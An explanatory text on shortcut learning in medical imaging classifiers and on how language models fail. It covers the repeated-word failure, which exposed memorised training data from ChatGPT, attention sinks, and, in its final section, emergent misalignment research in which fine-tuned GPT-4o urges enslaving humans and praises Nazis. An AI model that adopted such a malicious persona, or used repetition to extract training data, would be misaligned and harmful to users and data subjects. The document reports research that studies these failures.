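Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. Of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2 per cent were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2 per cent from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0 per cent from a network in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai images showed inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai images also counted pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility.

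The researchers trained a network with about seven million weights on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both. The table gives the AUC on new images, where guessing scores 0.5.

| Training images | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

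The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled images, but no higher than 0.805 within either hospital. The difference comes from ranking Mount Sinai's patients above those from NIH. Roughly 92 per cent of the pneumonia images in the pooled test came from Mount Sinai, and about 80 per cent of the other images came from NIH. A rule that scores images only by hospital, high for Mount Sinai and low for NIH, therefore has an AUC of about (0.92 + 0.80)/2 = 0.86. Zech and colleagues tested such a rule and obtained 0.861.

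The researchers trained another network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9 per cent of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in a corner of the image to mark left or right, but the network could also identify the hospital from other parts of the image. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, the network could identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty from each of 36 regions on average.

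This shows that a pneumonia classifier could use the hospital to make its predictions. To test whether it does, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients each. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5 per cent, and only the split of cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at the training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
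|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the classifier did at the training hospitals, but its scores in Indiana were lower than with balanced data. Because the researchers changed only the distribution of cases, this is good evidence that the imbalance caused the network to learn the shortcut. The Indiana scores are imprecise, since only 39 images there showed pneumonia. The network still learned about the disease despite the shortcut, since in the earlier table the network trained on both hospitals had the highest score in Indiana as well.

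Training a separate classifier for each hospital would not remove the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The pneumonia rates were 41.1 per cent on the wards and 32.8 per cent in the emergency department. The researchers noticed only after looking through the images that the departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the hospital stored the emergency images with black and white reversed.

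Other shortcuts work in every hospital but are of little use to doctors. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, which appears in later X-rays. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues in which a classifier for collapsed lungs had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. Treatment had changed the data, as it had for the asthma patients in the pneumonia records. The classifier did worse on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

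### COVID-19 classifiers that relied on text markers

In 2020, many research groups reported that their networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Their training data often took COVID-19 images from one source and images of other patients from another, so a network could get the diagnosis right just by identifying the source. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built classifiers in the same way to find out what such networks learn.

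The researchers built two datasets. The first followed common practice, combining 408 COVID-19 images, mostly from scientific papers and websites, with 112,120 images of other patients from NIH. The second used images from the Valencia region of Spain for both groups of patients, which should have left fewer differences between the groups. The researchers tested each classifier on new images from its own dataset and on images from the other dataset. Classifiers trained on the first dataset lost half of their predictive performance on the second. Those trained on the Spanish images also did much worse on the first dataset, so using a single region had not solved the problem.

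DeGrave and colleagues considered two other possible reasons for the fall. One was that the networks were too complex, but simpler models did no better. The other was that X-rays chosen for publication might show clearer signs of disease than those of patients with a positive laboratory test, but the fall remained when the researchers counted only Spanish images in which a radiologist had seen evidence of COVID-19.

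They then used saliency maps to search for the shortcuts. The saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left-right markers, arrows added for publication, the diaphragm and the edges of the image. A saliency map shows which areas affect a classifier's output but not which property of those areas matters. The researchers therefore also trained CycleGAN, the image translator that hid roof details in street maps, to turn X-rays of other patients into X-rays of COVID-19 patients and back. CycleGAN made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders.

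The classifiers usually gave the translated images the opposite label. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that CycleGAN had altered most of the features the classifiers used. But the visible alterations may not have caused the change in label, because CycleGAN can also make changes too faint to see, and such changes can mislead image classifiers.

Editing images by hand gave more direct evidence. The researchers swapped the text markers between an X-ray of a COVID-19 patient and one of another patient. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the second patient and fell by a factor of about 280 for the first. Of 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size, at most four had a larger effect when swapped. In another patient's X-ray, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to appear in COVID-19 images, multiplied the odds by about 700. These edits show that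 markers and position can change a diagnosis, but tests on a few images can't show how much of the classifiers' overall accuracy depended on these features.

Testing on images from new hospitals can miss a shortcut that exists there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that in both datasets, networks could recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back or back to front. If either is related to COVID-19 everywhere, a classifier can use it and still pass the test. They concluded that only a minority of their classifiers' performance came from real signs of the disease. This is an estimate, because they did not measure how much of the performance that carried over to new hospitals was due to shortcuts.

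Changing the data seems to matter more than changing the network. Janizek told Physics World that new network designs had a limited effect, while better data had "a very sizable impact". *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* describes a similar finding by Rafferty and Rajan, who compared four large X-ray collections. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023), networks that could use only an image's sharpness or contrast still predicted the COVID-19 label in COVIDx, a dataset assembled by computer scientists. They failed on three datasets assembled by medical professionals, so those datasets lack these two shortcuts but may contain others.

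### Race recognition and the explanations tested

A classifier that uses race as a shortcut could give different results for patients with the same disease. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race (Asian, Black or White), which radiologists generally believed X-rays do not reveal. On chest X-rays from hospitals outside the training data, the AUC ranged from 0.91 to 0.98. Networks that distinguished Black from White patients reached an AUC of 0.81 on mammograms and up to 0.96 on chest CT scans.

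In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025), three radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience in chest imaging, tried to identify the race, sex and age of patients from 480 X-rays. A simple classifier outperformed them using the hidden activations of a foundation model, a large network trained once and then adapted to many tasks.

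Gichoya and colleagues tested many possible explanations. In some tests, they tried to predict race without the image, using only a characteristic that might differ between groups. In others, they removed information from the image and measured how well a network could still recognise race.

| Possible source of information | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body size | Predict race from body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
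| Disease | Predict race from diagnoses alone | 0.61 or less |
| Disease | Use only X-rays with no disease found | 0.91 to 0.95 |
| Breast density and age | Predict race from these alone | 0.61 |
| Bone density | Remove the brightest parts of the X-ray | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| Several characteristics | Combine age, sex, disease and body size | 0.65 or less |
| Fine detail | Reduce the image to 160 × 160 pixels | above 0.95 |
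| Image quality | Add noise | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Image quality | Blur the image | 0.64 to 0.72 |
| A particular area | Cover the areas a saliency map highlights | 0.67 or more |

They also filtered the images. One filter kept only the fine texture, and networks still recognised race after the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray. Another filter kept only the broad shapes, and performance fell substantially only when the images were severely degraded. In most cases, networks did almost as well with images cropped to one ninth as with whole images.

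These results rule out several simple explanations. Body-mass index, for instance, predicts race less well than the X-ray does, so the networks cannot be recognising race only through body size. The tests that removed information are harder to interpret because, as with ablation, removing one part may change little if other parts carry the same information. The bone test may also have left some bone visible, as Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge. In their summary of results, they report an AUC of only 0.75 after training on data in which diseases were equally common in each group. Disease may therefore contribute more than the other tests suggest, unless the balanced training data were less informative.

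Race recognition works better on some kinds of image than others. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022), networks could recognise age and sex from heart ultrasound videos, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not generalise well between hospitals. The race predictions seemed to depend on characteristics that differ between racial groups in large populations.

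### Information that a network encodes but does not use

Classifiers sometimes make different errors for different racial groups. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) examines cases in which a classifier wrongly reports that a patient is healthy. Gichoya and colleagues say the study found more such errors for Black and female patients than for White and male ones, and they write that classifiers "appear to make use of" their ability to recognise race. However, a network may encode race in its hidden layers without using it for the diagnosis.

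*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) examines a test that researchers often use to check whether a disease classifier uses race. The test uses a probe to predict race from the classifier's last hidden layer. If the probe fails, the classifier's final layer is unlikely to be using race, but if it succeeds, the final layer may or may not be using it.

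This is true even when the classifier uses every unit that the probe reads. Suppose the last hidden layer has two units, the disease score is h1 + h2, and the probe calculates h1 − h2.

| Patient | h1 | h2 | Disease score | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, group A | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Ill, group B | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Healthy, group A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Healthy, group B | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The probe identifies every patient's group, but the disease score is the same for both groups. If the classifier calculated 2·h1 + h2 instead, ill patients would score 5 in group A and 4 in group B, and the group would affect the diagnosis. The probe would give the same results with either formula.

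Glocker and colleagues therefore examined the errors more closely, using two large public X-ray collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. They set each classifier's cut-off so that it wrongly reported "no finding" for 20 per cent of the patients who had a finding. Among Black patients, this error rate was 23 per cent in CheXpert and 25 per cent in MIMIC-CXR. When they tested each classifier on the other collection, the differences depended on the test images. The rate for Black patients in CheXpert was 23 per cent whichever collection the classifier was trained on.

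The make-up of the test groups appeared to be partly responsible for the apparent bias. Black patients in both collections were younger on average, and their rates of disease also differed. Glocker and colleagues resampled the test patients to balance the racial groups in number, age and disease. The classifiers' rates for Black patients then fell to 20 and 21 per cent, so most of the apparent bias disappeared. But for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, the classifiers still detected a smaller share of cases in Black patients than in White patients.

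Training networks to predict race and sex along with disease, which encourages the shared hidden layers to encode race, had an inconsistent effect on errors. The rate of wrong "no finding" results for Black patients rose from 25 to 27 per cent in MIMIC-CXR but fell from 23 to 22 per cent in CheXpert. These experiments show that neither a successful probe nor a difference in error rates proves that a classifier uses race, though the experiments don't rule out that it does.

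### Image settings and shared cut-offs

Some of the race information probably comes from how staff take and process the images. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, reports that acquisition and processing settings influence race recognition, and that correcting for them reduces underdiagnosis bias. If staff X-rayed one group more often in bed with a portable machine, for example, a network could learn to associate that view with the group, even though the view doesn't reflect a difference in anatomy. Gichoya and colleagues had assumed that hospitals in two of their collections took X-rays in the same way regardless of race. Lotter's result casts doubt on this assumption, though the settings may not account for all of the race recognition.

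*RadDiff* (2026) attributes race recognition largely to non-biological differences. Its software describes in words how two sets of X-rays differ. It compared X-rays of White and Asian patients whose race a classifier had predicted with more than 95 per cent confidence. A classifier could use the differences between the sets, but the comparison does not show that it does. The images that Gichoya's team could not recognise as X-rays also suggest that a verbal description may miss some of the relevant information.

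Researchers have studied whether classifiers that encode more race information are also less fair. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023) proposes this comparison as a test for shortcuts. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang and colleagues (2024) found information about age, sex and race in the hidden layers of many disease classifiers. According to an MIT news report republished by Everyday AI, the models that predicted these characteristics best also had the largest fairness gaps. This is consistent with the models using race as a shortcut, but some other difference between them could have affected both how well they predicted race and how fair they were.

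A more recent experiment found that reducing the race information does not necessarily reduce the diagnostic gap between racial groups. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) trained classifiers on X-rays with everything outside the lungs masked. On images from another hospital, the AUC for predicting race fell from 0.623 to 0.566. The average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups hardly changed, from 0.078 to 0.079, and overall diagnostic accuracy fell. Cropping the images around the lungs preserved accuracy better and reduced the difference slightly, to 0.068.

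*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) finds the difference at the cut-off that turns a score into a diagnosis. If every patient in one group scores 0.1 higher, the group's internal ranking and AUC stay the same, but more of its healthy members will exceed a shared cut-off. The study tested 299 classifiers and found no significant difference in AUC between racial groups, but false-positive rates differed significantly for 259 of the classifiers in MIMIC-CXR and 140 in CheXpert.

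The differences were about as large for classifiers whose hidden layers had trained on racially balanced data. They also appeared in all 13 classifiers whose hidden layers started from random weights, so they can arise without the networks learning race during pretraining. A race shortcut is still possible, because even random hidden layers pass on much of the image, and a final layer trained on their output could pick up something related to race.

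### What remains unexplained

Researchers have identified some of the triggers for the hospital and COVID-19 shortcuts, such as text markers, and the cause in training, where the source of an image predicted the diagnosis. They have not traced the computation that connects the two. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* describes experiments with artificial shortcuts that offer a clue about where to look. Noise spread across the whole image affected the earlier layers, while a small red square appeared as a shortcut in the later ones.

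Researchers only partly know which features of an X-ray reveal the patient's race to a classifier, and it is unclear how often classifiers use race in a diagnosis. A more direct test would remove the race information from a hidden layer and check whether the diagnosis changes. In the example with two units, replacing h1 and h2 with their average removes it. An ill patient in group A then goes from (2, 1) to (1.5, 1.5). The score h1 + h2 stays at 3, but 2·h1 + h2 falls from 5 to 4.5, which shows that the second classifier was using the group. Real networks are harder to test because they may encode race in several directions that overlap with signs of disease, and an earlier layer may already have used race.

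## Language models that fail to repeat a word

Some language models, when asked to repeat one word over and over, do so for a while and then drift into unrelated text. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) reports that ChatGPT repeated the word "poem" several hundred times before it drifted. The text that followed was often nonsense, but a small fraction consisted of passages copied directly from its training data. Researchers have got much further in explaining this failure than in explaining how an X-ray classifier gets from a text marker to a diagnosis, which nobody has traced.

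*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced the failure in several openly available models to one or two neurons in each. These neurons normally identify the first word of a text, but a long run of identical words activates them by mistake.

### How attention works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Many models put a special token at the start of every text. Current language models are transformers, which keep a vector of activations for each token. Every layer adds to this vector, and researchers call the running total the residual stream.

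Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately using ordinary hidden units. The attention part consists of several heads working in parallel. A head computes a query, a key and a value for every token, all of them vectors. To update a token, it compares that token's query with the keys of all tokens up to and including that one, which gives each of them a score. It then turns the scores into weights:

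weight of token j = e^(score of j) / (sum of e^(score) over all these tokens)

The head outputs the average of the values, weighted by these weights. A token cannot attend to later tokens, a rule called causal masking, because the model learns by predicting the next token.

A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so it must distribute its attention even when no earlier token is relevant. Models put the spare attention on a token that contributes little, usually the first, which researchers call an attention sink. If the first token scores 5 and nine others score 0, the first gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 9), or 94 per cent of the attention, and each of the others gets 0.6 per cent. In Meta's Llama models and other widely used ones, the first token often receives the most attention in 98 per cent of heads, according to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey.

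In the example above, removing the first token would raise each other token's weight from 0.6 to 11 per cent, although those tokens would be no more relevant. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, showed how much models depend on the opening tokens. To save memory, they let Llama-2-13B use only the latest 1,024 tokens of a 65,000-token book. Its predictions became almost useless, with a perplexity of 5,158. When the model kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, perplexity was 5.40. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks gave a perplexity of 5.60, so their position matters much more than their meaning. Xiao and colleagues suggest that models settle on the opening tokens because every later token can attend to them.

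### Activations thousands of times larger than the rest

Sink tokens have a few extremely large activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, gave Llama-2-7B a short text and examined the roughly 40,000 activations in the residual stream after a middle layer. The median size was 0.2, but the largest was 2,622. At most four activations were this extreme. They belonged to the first token and the first full stop or line break, and always occupied positions 1415 and 2533 in the token's vector. They appeared abruptly in the second layer and stayed nearly constant until close to the final layer.

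Setting these few massive activations to zero cut the model's average accuracy on five tests from 68.95 to 36.75 per cent, while setting them to their average values left accuracy at 68.94 per cent. The model therefore depends on these activations, but only as constants, because they carry almost no information about the particular text.

These constants help turn a token into a sink. Before a layer computes queries, keys and values, it rescales each token's vector to a standard size. If two entries are in the thousands and the rest are around 1 or below, rescaling shrinks the rest to almost nothing. All tokens with massive activations therefore get nearly the same key, whatever word they stand for, and an attention head can learn queries that match it.

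Sun and colleagues also investigated why training produces massive activations. They trained a version of GPT-2, a small older model, with an extra learned key and value in every attention head to receive spare attention. The massive activations disappeared, and the model performed as well as the standard version. This is good evidence that massive activations make up for something missing from the standard design, at least in a model of that size.

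### Why many copies look like one word

Yona and colleagues first observed that repeated words in Llama-2-7B attract about as much attention as the first token of an ordinary sentence. The vectors for the repeated words were also unusually long, and grew longer with more repetitions until they resembled the first token's. This suggested that the model was treating each copy as if it began a text.

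Yona and colleagues examined how Llama-2 recognises a first token. In the model's first attention layer, a token's query matches its own key poorly, so heads attend mainly to other tokens. Causal masking prevents tokens from attending to later ones, so the first token can attend only to itself, and its output is only its own value. They found that this difference lets a single neuron in the same layer's feed-forward part separate first tokens from later ones perfectly.

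The attention layer detects the absence of mixing between different values, which is not quite the same as detecting the first token. Suppose the value of "poem" is the single number 4. A lone "poem" produces an output of 4, and so does the last of a thousand "poem"s, because a weighted average of identical numbers is the same whatever the weights. Position information does not change this output, because in these models it affects only the queries and keys, which determine the weights.

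In practice, an instruction or other text comes before the run, and its values do get mixed in. Their influence shrinks as the run grows. With ten earlier tokens, 1,000 copies and equal weights, the earlier tokens make up 10/1,010 of the average, or 1 per cent. If each of them received ten times the weight of a copy, they would still make up only 9 per cent. Yona and colleagues prove that after the first layer's attention part, the last copy's vector differs from that of a lone word by at most

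2 · r · k · e^δ / n

where k is the number of earlier tokens, n is the number of copies, r is the length of the longest value vector, and δ is a constant that limits how strongly the layer can favour one token over another. The feed-forward part that follows can enlarge this difference only by a constant factor, so it still shrinks towards zero as the run grows. Yona and colleagues extend this result to any number of layers. In the limit, the model's next prediction is the one it would make if the whole text were the single word "poem" and nobody had given an instruction. A test on Llama-2 with 500 copies of words such as "cat" and "the" showed the first attention layer's output approaching its output for the word alone.

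### The neurons that amplify the signal

The second layer turns this weak signal into massive activations. Yona and colleagues looked for the neurons responsible by ranking them by how much each added to the start token's vector, then setting the top candidates to zero. Zeroing one or two neurons sharply shortened the vectors for both the start token and repeated words. The table gives the number of repetitions needed to create a sink in each model.

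| Model | Repetitions | Layer | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1-7B | 450 | third | 1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,000 | second | 2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 4,000 | second | 2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1,200 | second | 2 |

A few neurons can have such a large effect partly because each one multiplies two weighted sums of its input. If the mark makes both sums ten times larger, the activation grows about a hundredfold. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes this as a quadratic amplifier that acts on tokens aligned with a particular trigger direction. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies a single coordinate of the vector entering the feed-forward part whose value determines whether a token develops massive activations. The coordinate's position is fixed for a given model.

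Yona and colleagues noticed that different heads in Llama-2's first layer handle different groups of tokens. They predicted from the mechanism that different tokens from the same group could also set off the neurons, and short sequences of such tokens did. A filter that blocks repeated words would therefore miss some inputs that cause the same internal error.

### The repair and its cost

Deleting the neurons would remove the false sinks, but it would also remove the real sink at the start of the text, which the model needs. Yona and colleagues therefore left the neurons' activations unchanged at the first token. At every later token, they replaced each neuron's activation with its value at the second token, where there is normally no sink. In Llama-2, they did this to only one neuron.

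In the examples, an unrepaired Llama-1 drifted from "poem" into a history of the United States in the 19th century, while a repaired one kept repeating the word it was given. These are individual outputs and don't show how often the repair works. The researchers also checked the repair for side effects with five standard tests of knowledge, common sense and truthfulness. The table shows the change in score in percentage points.

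| Test | Llama-1-7B | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +0.12 | +0.97 | −0.83 |
| HellaSwag | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.48 |
| TruthfulQA | −1.83 | +0.24 | −1.11 |
| WinoGrande | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.48 |
| ARC | +0.26 | −0.18 | −0.51 |

Yona and colleagues call these changes negligible. That seems fair for the Llama models, apart from Llama-1's drop on TruthfulQA, but Mistral's score fell on all five tests, which looks more like a small real decline than noise. The repair also does not remove the underlying weakness, since the averaging argument applies to any transformer with causal masking.

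The explanation has other gaps. Yona and colleagues don't know why some words, including "dust", never created sinks in Llama-2 however often they were repeated. They observed the exact behaviour of the first attention layer only in Llama-2. They also did not find out why the drifting text is sometimes memorised. Llama's training data are not public, so they looked for memorised text in Pythia-12B, whose training data are. After 50 repetitions of "as", Pythia-12B wrote a paragraph about 3D printing that resembled a page in its training data. The paragraph paraphrased a fairly standard explanation, so it is weak evidence of memorisation.

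### Tests on other models in 2026

In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) tested the central idea directly. They forced the 16th token of ordinary text to attend only to itself, as the first token must, and measured the share of attention heads that gave that token more than 0.3 of their attention on average.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.01 | 0.84 |
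| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.04 | 0.15 |

By contrast, changing the position information in the first token's key had little effect. This intervention supports the account in models that Yona and colleagues did not examine, although those models may implement the mechanism differently from Llama-2.

Kiya and colleagues then used sequences of 64 identical tokens with no start token. In Llama-3.2-3B, massive activations appeared at every position. When they inserted one different token near the beginning, the massive activations appeared only before it. This fits the finding that text with a normal beginning needs hundreds or thousands of copies to produce the effect, many more than these sequences contained. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) likewise reports that in Qwen3-4B and BLOOM, every position behaves like a sink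 when the input is one repeated token.

In Pythia-1B and Mistral-7B, the results were weaker and depended more on the choice of words. In Mistral, the special start token seems to matter more than the first position. When Kiya and colleagues moved the token to the 16th position, 64 per cent of attention heads concentrated on it there, and only 17 per cent concentrated on the first position.

Other work challenges the link between massive activations and sinks. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) added a gate to the attention layers of small models. This cut the average largest activation from 74.9 to 36.2, but attention to the sink did not fall correspondingly. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes a change to training that suppressed massive activations but not the sinks. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the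 Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) clamped the extreme activations in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama and concluded that their causal role depends on the architecture. Suppressing massive activations may therefore not remove false sinks from every model.

Repetition can also affect models well before a run is long enough to create sinks. In *When More Becomes Less*, Wang (2026) repeated a noun up to 30 times and measured how likely 13 models were to produce it one clause later. In Qwen2.5-14B, the noun's average probability peaked at 22 per cent after three copies and fell to 6.5 per cent after 30. Wang does not claim that attention sinks cause this, so it may be a separate effect.

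### Unexplained patches in vision transformers

Vision transformers have a similar quirk. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that about 2.4 per cent of image patches in DINOv2, a large model, had vectors roughly ten times as long as the others. These patches received heavy attention within the model, although most lay in plain background, such as sky. The long vectors emerged only after a third of training and only in the three largest of six model sizes.

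A probe could locate an ordinary patch in the image 41.7 per cent of the time, but an outlier only 22.8 per cent of the time. Given a single patch from a photograph of an aircraft, a probe could name the type of aircraft 79.1 per cent of the time from an outlier, compared with 17.1 per cent from an ordinary patch. Darcet and colleagues proposed that the model discards the content of redundant patches and reuses them to store information about the whole image. They added extra blank tokens, called registers, to the model and retrained it. The outliers disappeared from the image patches, and a method for locating objects using the model's activations improved from 35.3 to 55.4 per cent on one dataset.

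Sun and colleagues suggest instead that the registers serve mainly as constants, like the massive activations in language models. When they replaced everything in the registers with averages over 10,000 images, the accuracy of a large DINOv2 model went from 86.3 to 86.2 per cent. The model therefore hardly needs any information the registers hold about a particular image to classify it. The probe results are compatible with this, because a probe can find information that a network does not use.

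Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, then found the neurons responsible for the outliers. In OpenCLIP, a model trained on images with captions, the outliers appeared just after the feed-forward part of layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons were consistently very active on them. The researchers selected ten such neurons from the early layers, copied each one's highest activation to a chosen patch and set it to zero elsewhere, which moved the outlier to that patch. They could also arrange outliers in the shape of a heart. The same intervention on random neurons had little effect.

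This made a repair possible without retraining. Setting the neurons to zero everywhere cut OpenCLIP's accuracy by about 20 per cent, but moving their activity to an added blank token left accuracy unchanged at 71.3 per cent. In DINOv2, the same repair raised the object-locating score from 32.2 to 53.8 per cent, nearly matching the 56.2 per cent of a model trained with registers. The repair barely helped OpenCLIP on that task. Neither study fully explains why some training methods produce outliers and others do not.

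### Why researchers could find these causes

The repeated-word failure has an unusually precise trigger. Investigators can change the word or the number of copies and keep everything else the same, whereas a patient's race may affect an X-ray in many ways at once. The failure also leaves an internal trace thousands of times larger than its surroundings, so investigators could look for the layer where it first appears and then for the neurons that produce it. Working backwards was important because, as Jiang and colleagues point out, the neurons they found have a role unrelated to what an image shows. Nobody could have discovered them by matching their activity to image content.

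So few neurons were involved that the researchers could test them by intervening on them. The same neurons produced both the useful attention sink and the false ones, whereas circuits that explain a model's normal behaviour can fail to explain its errors.

All of this required access to the models' weights. ChatGPT's weights are not public, so outside researchers cannot check whether similar neurons caused the failure that Nasr and colleagues first reported in ChatGPT.

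## Language models that turned broadly malicious after training on insecure code

Further training can introduce new failures in a released model, including on subjects far from the training data. In an experiment first published in February 2025, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to write code with security holes. When they asked it about other things, it sometimes claimed that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology or suggested hiring a hitman. They used the term "emergent misalignment" for this effect, in which training on one narrow kind of harmful example makes a model harmful on many unrelated subjects.

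Researchers have since found that they can strengthen or weaken the malicious behaviour by shifting such a model's activations along certain directions. It is less clear why training on insecure code moves a model along those directions.

### Six thousand coding examples

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code. Each request came with an answer that contained a vulnerability and no comment or warning. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code in the answer also gives everyone on the computer permission to read, change and run the copy. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o wrote insecure code for more than 80 per cent of new coding requests, as the researchers had intended.

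The researchers then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second language model scored each answer for harm and coherence, so that gibberish would not count as misaligned. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, while the fine-tuned version gave them 20 per cent of the time. The rate was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The rate also depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the original team's wider set of 48 questions gave a rate of only 6 per cent.

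The team discovered this effect by accident, according to Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Betley and colleagues write that the results surprised even researchers in the field.

The most informative control used the same insecure code, but the user explicitly asked for vulnerabilities, for example to teach a security class. Models trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on secure code. Insecure code alone therefore cannot have caused the misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intent matters, because giving flawed code to a security teacher who asked for it is helpful, while slipping it to an unsuspecting user looks malicious.

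Unlike models trained to comply with harmful requests, the fine-tuned models usually refused such requests, but they gave harmful answers to harmless questions.

Betley and colleagues tested whether the effect depends on the training that turns a language model into a polite assistant. They fine-tuned a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no assistant training. The model answered every question with code, so they embedded the questions in a small web application. It then gave misaligned answers at a high rate after training on insecure code but not after training on secure code. The exact rate is uncertain because some answers, such as a script that displays "join my cult", are both insecure code and malicious messages.

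The researchers also checked whether they could stop training after the model had learned to write insecure code but before it became malicious. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the coding behaviour began to change first. After about 40 steps, the model became more broadly misaligned than the control, but it was still getting better at writing insecure code. Stopping early enough to avoid the misalignment would therefore also have cut short its learning of insecure code.

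### Comparing the model before and after

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the internal mechanism by comparing GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning. They first showed that the effect can occur without training on code. They had GPT-4o write wrong answers in areas such as health, law and car maintenance, then trained copies of GPT-4o on each set. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the copy trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice.

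They then used a sparse autoencoder to find which features fine-tuning had made more active. Their search had four steps:

1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on 44 questions that might draw out misaligned answers, and record how active each of the autoencoder's 2.1 million features is.
2. Rank the features by how much their average activity rose after fine-tuning, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Steer the original model with each of these features by adding its direction to the activations, and keep the ten that cause the most misalignment without making the answers incoherent.
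4. Look at the texts that activate these ten features most, and name the features accordingly.

The feature with the strongest effect, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona" feature, responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a plainer account of the same work, gives examples including German airmen joking about attacks on civilians and a scheming fictional character. In chatbot conversations, the feature responded most to prompts that tell the model to play a character without rules. Six of the other nine features had some connection with sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice.

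Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. OpenAI reports that subtracting it almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice. In the original model, steering strong enough to cause misalignment sometimes also produced answers that were incoherent or ended abruptly.

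As with h1 and h2 in the alarm network, these interventions are better evidence of cause than the rise in activity alone.

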